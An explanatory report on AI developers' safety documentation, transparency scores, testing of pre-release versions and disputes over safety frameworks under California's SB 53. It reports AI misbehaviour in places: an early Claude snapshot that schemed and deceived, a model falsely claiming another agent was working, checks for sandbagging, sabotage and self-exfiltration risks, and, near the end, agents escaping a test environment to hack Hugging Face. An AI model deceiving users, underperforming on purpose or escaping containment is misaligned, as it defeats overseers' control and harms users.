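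Two analysts scored most tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies could object before publication. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so it is unclear from the study whether people unconnected with the standard would reach the same scores. They chose the three reports, which the developers wrote before the standard existed, because these were among the most detailed of their time. Other companies had published far less about chemical and biological testing, or nothing.

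### What five developers chose to cover

Model reports are hard to compare partly because they cover different subjects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models available in late 2025.

| Model | What the developer emphasised |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Red-teaming by several outside organisations, biological and cyber risk, deception and flattery |
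| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Models acting as agents, alignment, simulated cyberattacks, cheating on tasks, the welfare of the model |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, energy use, frontier safety |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, running the model at lower precision, fine-tuning, safeguards |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to adversarial prompts, knowledge useful to both science and weapons |

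Some of these differences make sense because the products differ. People can download Llama 4 and run it on their own machines, so they need to know how it behaves at lower precision and how to fine-tune it. Customers who use GPT-5 through OpenAI's servers cannot change its precision. But a hospital that wants to know which of the five models is least likely to deceive its staff would find a long discussion of deception in some reports and little in others. The table shows what each developer emphasizes, so a subject missing from a row may still appear briefly in that developer's documents.

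Model reports vary in length as much as in subject. OpenAI's GPT-5 card is many times longer than Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long report can still omit what a reader needs, as the o3 example shows.

The timing of reports has become more regular. OpenAI and Anthropic published the o3 and Claude 4 reports on the day they released the models, and Google began doing the same with its Gemini 3 previews. All three were already publishing reports by launch, at least for their main releases, when SB 53 began to require this at the start of 2026. They can still postpone or leave out details.

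### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, and 36 cover its use and effects. Some indicators depend on timing. For example, a company gets the point for evaluating risks only if it ran the tests before release and published the results at the same time as the model.

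The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information. AI agents helped with the search, and people checked everything the agents found. Companies could then dispute their scores and add disclosures.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

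Companies disclosed more about tests, but many gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce their results, and only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. That omission affects almost every score in a model report, because a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

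The average was down by almost a third from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and two of them tied for last place. The 2024 average had risen partly because companies could, for the first time, reveal new facts in the reports they submitted.

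Comparing each company's scores across the two years is more informative, since every company faced the same harder list. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, which the new indicators alone could explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Losses as large as Meta's and Mistral's are difficult to attribute to the indicators when other companies lost only a few points. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers in 2025, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon figures it had given a year earlier.

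The index measures how open a company is, so it is only a rough guide to the quality of its safety reporting. A developer could publish excellent safety tests and still score below 50 if it did not disclose details of its data, its largest customers and its water use. Companies that prepared their own submissions scored considerably higher, perhaps because open companies are more willing to take part or because participating companies find points the researchers would have missed.

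### Automated scores and ordinary model cards

Mamirov and colleagues used a cheaper method, which cost less than $3 in total. Their software searched the web for documentation of 50 models, and three language models then decided by majority vote whether each item on a list was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%.

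xAI was among the best on this measure but shared last place on the Stanford index. The two lists measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks and 20% to data, hardware and energy, whereas the Stanford team gave equal weight to all 100 indicators, a third of which concern what goes into the model. Mamirov's scorers could also give credit for a description that the Stanford team would have found too vague. A company that writes a good deal about refusals and adversarial prompts but keeps its data secret would do well on Mamirov's list and badly on Stanford's.

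The Stanford scores deserve more trust, because people checked each disclosure and companies could contest them. In the Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues describe 23 items, but their table of weights has 36, so readers cannot be sure which list the language models used. They took their regulatory baseline from Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models come under other annexes, so a high score does not mean that a developer has met its European duties.

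The Atlas is more useful for showing which subjects developers neglect. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 on child safety. Each subject was worth four points per model, or 200 in total, so developers missed 74% of the available credit for documenting tests of deception. Some of the 50 were vision models, for which such a test may make little sense, so the figure probably overstates the neglect among chatbots.

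Most models are far from the frontier. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. They found that 67% had a model card and more than 600,000 did not. Half of the cards had fewer than about 238 words, or roughly one page, while Mitchell and colleagues had proposed one or two pages in 2018. The shortest had 11 characters. As people adapted one model from another, the cards tended to become shorter and to contain more text from templates and automatic generators.

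Laufer and colleagues counted cards and measured their length but did not assess their contents. Mamirov and colleagues examined the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% described the model's architecture and gave its scores on standard benchmarks. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 97 different headings for information about how to use a model, which makes automatic comparison difficult. Many models on the site are hobby projects or lightly modified copies, and a missing card for one of these matters much less than a missing section in OpenAI's or Google's report.

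### SemiAnalysis and the Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of those 31 had a result available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that did not meet its definition of a published safety result.

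SemiAnalysis counted only specific results, such as a test of harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, that a reader could match to a named model. It did not count a company's statement that it had trained the model to be safe. The researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports, and recorded when each model appeared and whether its weights were public. They did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, as the news site Arab48 (2026) explains.

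That last rule is strict and lowers the percentage. If a company releases one model in eight sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest, it has covered one release in eight. The rule makes sense, because a smaller version may refuse fewer harmful requests than a larger one. But the 3.6% is a share of releases, not of model families. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the nine companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their versions differently. The count also goes back to 2021, before publishing safety results was common anywhere, and includes 116 research models alongside 741 meant for products.

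The firm did not give comparable figures for American developers, so its count does not show how much wider the gap is in China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably do much better on their main models, but smaller versions that share a flagship's report would lower their results. The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public results covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and this finding does not depend on how it divided versions.

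Chinese rules partly explain this. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and its new AI Safety Governance Framework discusses models that deceive their evaluators but attaches no mandatory duties to a model's capabilities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on a Shanghai AI conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Chinese regulators concentrate on content, so a company can meet its obligations without publishing anything about biological risk. Some people Asia Society met also blamed American chip export restrictions, which they said left less computing power for testing.

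### What a missing result means

SemiAnalysis searched public documents, so it may have missed private tests. There is direct evidence that tests take place in China without a public result for each model. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them as medium risk. But most of its test results are anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes. Customers of one of those companies could know that its models had been tested without knowing the rating of the one they use. Arab48 reports that DeepSeek also says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but such a general description cannot be matched to a version.

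A Western report may also omit a result because the developer had not finished the test, had reported the result only for a larger model in the same family, had given it to a regulator in confidence, or had removed it as sensitive. Such omissions can mislead readers, as one did when Google left dangerous-capability results out of its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and published them three weeks later.

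A missing test result is some evidence that the company ran no test, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the company publishes the tests it runs. If it publishes nine out of ten, a missing result multiplies the odds that it ran no test by ten. If it publishes one in twenty, a missing result raises those odds by only about 5%. A gap in the biological section of an Anthropic report would therefore be a reason to ask questions, while the same gap in a report from a company that hardly ever publishes results would be almost no evidence about its testing.

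Mandatory reports should make omissions more informative. If a large developer's SB 53 report on a new frontier model omits biological weapons, then the developer's framework did not call for that assessment, the developer redacted the summary, or it broke the law. Developers normally have to acknowledge redactions. Outsiders can check the framework themselves and ask the Attorney General about the other two possibilities, but only for models above the computing threshold.

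### Reasons for short and late reports

Developers usually write reports on tight commercial schedules, and several internal teams and outside evaluators may have to finish their tests in the same few weeks, as McCaslin and colleagues describe. Mamirov and colleagues add that engineers, safety staff and communications staff often work separately, so somebody has to assemble the results from scattered internal documents. These conditions explain errors and gaps well, but they are a weaker excuse for lateness, because the company also chooses the release date. They also don't explain why reports omit facts that were easy to find. For example, the paper that introduced a benchmark often gives the number of questions and the scores of human experts, so adding them to a report takes minutes.

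Commercial secrecy better explains what companies disclose about training. A rival could learn something valuable from a company's data sources or how it divides its computing power, and the Stanford team found that these were among the subjects companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95 points, so a company can reveal nearly all of this and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may want to know where the data came from, so openness probably harms it less than it would harm OpenAI. Secrecy explains much less about safety tests, because a competitor gains little from learning a confidence interval or how many times Google ran a virology test.

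Misuse is the strongest reason for leaving out particular details. A sample question from a test on biological weapons might help someone plan an attack, and publishing many questions could spoil the test, because developers might train later models on them. Reed and colleagues answer that publishing one question, with sensitive parts blacked out, would show readers what kind of test it was without either harm. They add that OpenAI has published redacted examples. Anthropic's Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions only as covering "biological weapons" and steps in turning an agent into a weapon. Readers cannot tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure, which are very different abilities. The danger of misuse justifies hiding most of the questions, but not what kind of questions they were.

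Despite these reasons, incomplete or late reports can harm the people who act on them. Incomplete results can make governments too relaxed, as when a saturated test hides an improvement, or too cautious, because officials who cannot see how a company tested a model may assume the worst. Other developers lose the chance to copy a good method or spot a bad one. The harm from a late report depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. If OpenAI publishes a worrying result a month after launching a model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model the next day. When a developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek does with its main models, people have already copied them, so a late report can only inform them about a model they already have.

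## When the tested model is not the released model

Even a detailed report published on launch day may describe a version of the model that no customer can use. Developers test checkpoints from earlier in training, versions without safeguards and versions tuned for a particular purpose. Some of these tests reveal more about risk than testing the finished product would, but they mislead readers who assume the results describe that product.

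### Why developers test other versions

Some tests take so long that the model has changed by the time they finish. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic asked nine biology experts to try to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), the experts worked with an earlier snapshot because this red-teaming takes longer than automated testing. Anthropic chose the snapshot based on automated test results and its staff's knowledge of how the snapshots differed.

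Six experts gave the model a 2, meaning it offered specific, usable information and saved an expert a lot of time. Two gave it a 3, and one rated it between 1 and 2. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights that a world-class specialist could offer. Anthropic would have treated a 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign that the model might help develop novel weapons. The experts rated the earlier snapshot, but Anthropic relied on their ratings when it assessed the released model.

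Outside testers often get an early checkpoint too, so that the developer can still act on what they find. In 2025 the evaluation company Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to a training problem that it then fixed, and reported that the final model was about as deceptive as other leading models. Apollo's early warning was useful, but it did not describe the released model.

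Developers also test versions that comply with almost any request, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" models. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on a virology test however much it knows, and an attacker might find a way around the refusals. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at most of its cyberattack tests when both ran without safeguards, but that the two performed about equally with safeguards. Customers needed the results with safeguards to know what the product would do, but those results alone would not have shown that the underlying ability had grown.

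### The highest score across several snapshots

Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the results in the Opus 4.7 system card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on. For the automated chemical and biological tests, however, Anthropic tested several snapshots and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same practice as a way to estimate the model's "capability ceiling".

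Testing earlier snapshots as well as the final one makes sense for deciding which safeguards a model needs. An ability that appears in one snapshot may reappear in the released model with better instructions or a little extra training. If Anthropic tested only the final snapshot and that snapshot happened to do badly, the company might choose safeguards that were too weak.

The same number is harder to interpret as a description of the released model. The highest of several snapshots' scores tends to overstate the model's ability, even if all the snapshots are equally capable. With five snapshots and normally distributed scores, the highest will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the true level. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of them. The final snapshot may have scored below 0.80, but readers can't tell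 from a single reported figure.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 could reflect the number of snapshots Anthropic tested, although its lead over Opus 4.8 is harder to explain that way. An outside researcher who got 0.55 from the released Opus 5 would not know whether the model had changed, the tests differed or the 0.59 came from a snapshot that Anthropic never released. Anthropic could remove most of this confusion by reporting the final snapshot's score beside the highest one and stating how many snapshots it tested.

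Pooling snapshots can hide other differences. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that the check depended on the model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning. A single rate for the mixture also cannot show whether the final model behaves like the partly trained ones.

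### When an early snapshot fails

Anthropic is more cautious when it reports the highest score, but it can be less cautious when it relies on an early snapshot's failure. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker at developing novel weapons, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had to run a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design project by itself. Each had to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the very similar GDF-11.

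Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early snapshot of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. In one run, the snapshot delivered 17 unranked designs after it gave up trying to avoid GDF-11. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributes the failures to the model getting stuck checking its own work, and acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale.

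Later training could have reduced that habit, so the experiment is weak evidence about the released model. Anthropic also describes the habit as a general limitation of Opus 5 that it saw in several other instances, which supports its conclusion further. The choice of snapshot probably mattered little here, because the company later decided that even Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold for novel weapons.

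Anthropic has also used failures by a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, to argue that Opus 4.7 could not replace the company's researchers. In one, Mythos Preview told a user that a second AI agent was making progress when that agent had never started work. Anthropic explained that it had used Mythos Preview for longer, and that Opus 4.7 was less capable overall and so probably had weaknesses at least as serious. This is a reasonable argument about whether Opus 4.7 could replace a researcher, but the examples are poor evidence of which mistakes its customers should expect, especially since the examples came from several snapshots of Mythos Preview.

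### One model with different safeguards

The version with fewer safeguards is sometimes a product too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company sells in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1, which is the version Anthropic used for its standard safety tests.

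Most customers therefore use a different configuration from the one tested. Fable 5.1 should give less dangerous help than the tests suggest in the areas its extra safeguards cover. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block some benign uses, so Fable 5.1 will also turn away some harmless requests that Mythos 5.1 would answer.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 included tests of the model as an agent without the product's additional safeguards. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This shows what could happen if those safeguards failed, but a reader who overlooked the test conditions would probably overestimate how readily the product helps attackers.

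| Test | Version tested | How the result may differ from the product |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, automated biology tests | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version; highest score reported | Higher score |
| Opus 4.7, expert red-teaming | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | More willing to help, but without the effects of later training |
| Opus 5, protein-design project | Early snapshot | Possibly weaker |
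| Fable 5.1, standard safety tests | Mythos 5.1 | Fewer refusals on biology and cybersecurity |
| Opus 5.5, tests as an agent | Without the additional production safeguards | Fewer blocked requests |

Exceptions like these lowered Anthropic's score in Abraham and Bucknall's study, but the company usually states them, so a patient reader can work out whether a result may be too high or too low.

### Two results for Claude Mythos Preview

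An outside evaluator can also publish different results under the same model name. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in 6 of 10. The institute said the checkpoint was newer, but readers of a chart or news article that attributes either figure to "Mythos Preview" can't tell which checkpoint was tested.

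Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that a month of further training doubled the success rate. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance in nearly one comparison in five. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so most researchers could not run more attempts or find out which result applied to the version in use.

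### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

On the website LMArena, users ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer. The site ranks the models by ratings calculated from these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta had earned that rating with another version, `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and a note on a chart said Meta had optimised it for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got different weights. After users noticed that the two versions wrote in very different styles, LMArena added the released one to its ranking. By 11 April it ranked 32nd, below several models that were months older.

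LMArena said that Meta had not followed its policy in the way it expected, and should have made clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. LMArena revised its rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with many custom variants, and that the experimental model was a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He attributed reports of uneven quality to hosts that were still adjusting their software.

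The two rankings and the difference between the versions are documented. Critics inferred that Meta intended to deceive people, but its announcement called the tested model an "experimental chat version", which is evidence against that. Still, few readers would have understood from this phrase that they could not download the model with the advertised score.

Researchers led by Shivalika Singh of Cohere's research lab reported later that month that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch. If Meta entered the best of them, its rating was probably inflated, just as the highest score across several snapshots is. That error leads a developer to take more precautions when the test is biological, but in an advertisement it makes the product look better than it is.

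### OpenAI's two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, about four months before customers could use it. ARC Prize, a non-profit that measures how well models solve unfamiliar visual puzzles, had tested a preview on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. The preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI also reported that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%.

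The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 scored much lower on both tests. ARC Prize measured 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, measured about 10%.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model used less computing power at every setting, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training, but told ARC Prize it had not trained the released model on any of them. A member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said shortly before the release that OpenAI had improved on the preview in many ways.

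OpenAI has acknowledged that the models differed, and outsiders have measured lower scores for the released one. Some critics concluded that OpenAI had misled the public about what o3 could do, but the size of the drop does not prove this, because the test conditions also changed. Epoch used 290 problems, while OpenAI had apparently used an earlier set of 180, and Epoch thought OpenAI might have given its model more computing power or better supporting software. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found.

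Altman's claim may also be true, since a faster and cheaper model can be more useful even if it solves fewer puzzles. But OpenAI used the name o3 for both models, so anyone who quotes 87.5% as o3's score is describing a model that OpenAI never sold, running with far more computing power than customers could use.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

In the o3 case, OpenAI confirmed the change of model soon after the release. Google was less clear about Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that lets a model reason for longer. On 12 February 2026 Google announced a major upgrade to the mode in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* and reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles o3 had attempted. ARC Prize verified the result. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the upgrade that day, and selected researchers and companies could apply for API access. Google did not name the underlying model in the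 announcement or mention any new safety tests.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests, which in its view showed that the upgrade could be released safely. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

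In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes this exchange and infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred to its predecessor's evaluations. She notes that the score was more than double Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%.

That comparison exaggerates the change because the 31.1% came from Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. Google had reported 45.1% for the earlier Deep Think in November 2025, so the upgrade nearly doubled Deep Think's score. Longer reasoning or better software around a model can also raise a score without new weights.

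But when Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, it described the model as the improved intelligence behind the previous week's upgrade, which strengthened Gallagher's inference. That description is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first reply, unless the spokesperson used "Gemini 3 Pro" loosely to include a further-trained version of the same model.

Part of Gallagher's criticism applies whichever model Google used. She notes that Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Nearly doubling the score on a reasoning test looks like a material increase even if the weights stayed the same. Google says it ran additional evaluations, so it may have met this commitment, though it gave no results in either reply.

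The model's identity mattered more under SB 53, which had been in force for six weeks when subscribers gained access on 12 February. If the upgrade ran on a new or substantially modified model that exceeded the law's computing threshold, Google had to publish a report by that day. Outsiders could not tell whether this requirement applied, because they did not know which weights Deep Think was using or how much computing power Google had used to train them.

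## Safety frameworks that change while models are judged by them

Whether Google had to retest the upgraded Deep Think depended partly on how one reads a sentence in its safety framework. Developers use such frameworks to decide in advance which test results will have consequences. They revise the frameworks, and outsiders sometimes disagree with developers about what the current text requires.

### From threshold to safeguard

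Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a few kinds of severe risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to attacking at scale, for example by running a whole attack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target. Under it, OpenAI does not release a High model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

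OpenAI staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and advises the company's leadership on whether to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

People have to judge what "sufficiently" means and which safeguards go with which threshold, so an edit to a framework can change the decision about a model that has not changed. As with behaviour specifications, readers need a version number to find the text that applied to a given model, and a change log to see what the developer changed and why.

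Safety frameworks carry status labels too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) kept the beta label for sixteen months, until April 2025. By then OpenAI had published its findings on six products, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, so it had used provisional rules to clear products it sold to the public. xAI's first framework, from February 2025, was a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project's newsletter.

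OpenAI dropped the "Beta" label in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework but still calls the framework a living document. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, although the first version had set a Critical threshold for it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that a company has to evaluate a risk long before it becomes a problem. The press report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) noted that OpenAI also reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections.

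| Framework | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | First version |
| xAI, draft framework | February 2025 | Mostly placeholders |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | The text in dispute in February 2026 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Fuller version, with a numerical limit on lying |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Shortly before January 2026 | Written to satisfy SB 53 |
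| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | February 2026 | Voluntary, without the earlier pledge to pause |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Written to meet regulatory obligations |
| OpenAI, next Preparedness Framework | Announced August 2026 | In preparation |

### California's 30-day rule

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

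The rule prevents developers from changing a framework quietly, but they can still loosen one as long as they explain why. The Legislature did not define "material", and no agency has to accept the justification. A developer could also adopt a looser framework, release a model under it the next day and publish the framework four weeks later. The Act does not require developers to keep old versions online, although outsiders need them to judge older models.

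### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that threshold, but it took the precaution because it could not rule out the possibility. The model had passed all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

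To guard against misuse by customers, OpenAI then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran an automated monitor over conversations and asked some heavy users to verify their identity. The dispute concerns a different danger, that the model itself might sabotage OpenAI's research or copy itself out of the company's computers. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only by reviewing it afterwards. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use.

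OpenAI argued that it did not need such a report. In a note in the system card, it said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a High cybersecurity model required these safeguards. It had meant that they were necessary only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A model would need both capabilities to carry out a long plan of sabotage. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy or tended to misbehave in this way.

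The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore possibly California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied. The spokesperson said the model had shown no long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

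OpenAI's rule is sensible as a policy, since hacking skill alone would not let a model carry out a long plan, but it is less convincing as an account of what the framework already required. OpenAI admits that the text can be read the other way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2 that predates the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered this type of safeguard. This one-line summary does not settle what the text meant, but it fits the Midas Project's reading better.

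The claim about autonomy is also hard to check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold, so it relied on substitutes such as the benchmark TerminalBench. Some evidence in the system card points against the claim. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government testing body, found that the model was still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research measured near-perfect scores on sabotage tasks, although these were short and the testers had told the model to commit sabotage. Neither result proves long-range autonomy. Still, OpenAI added safeguards because it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, but left them out despite being uncertain about its autonomy.

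OpenAI failed to comply with its framework if the Midas Project's reading is right, and the Act contains no exception for unclear drafting. If OpenAI's reading is right, the note may still fall under the 30-day rule, because it narrows the circumstances in which readers would have expected safeguards. OpenAI could argue that clarifying a text is not modifying it, but if a court disagreed, the company should have published a revised framework by 7 March. It promised to clarify the wording in a future version, which it was still preparing in August. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

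### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. On the page introducing it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts of the earlier one to specific regulatory obligations.

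By September the Midas Project had a new complaint, that OpenAI had not published the safety tiers it had committed to. OpenAI had said it would give each new model a tier from one to three in every category, with different safeguards for each tier. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that it had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. At up to $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release once.

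OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It pointed to the system cards, where it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. This answers part of the complaint, because readers could learn a good deal about Astra's hacking ability from the card. For that category, OpenAI arguably reported the substance in different terms.

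The answer is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. OpenAI had also stopped tracking persuasion, the closest equivalent to harmful manipulation, in 2025. Either OpenAI assigned no tiers in these two categories, or it assigned them and left them out of the summaries that SB 53 requires. Both look hard to reconcile with the commitment as Nolan and Forlini describe it, unless OpenAI can show that it gave the same information elsewhere.

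This allegation is simpler than the one in February because it doesn't require interpreting an unclear sentence. A reader can search a system card for a tier and find it missing. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by adding a short table to each card.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California has since taken action against OpenAI, but over a different matter. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring compliance with California law across the AI industry.

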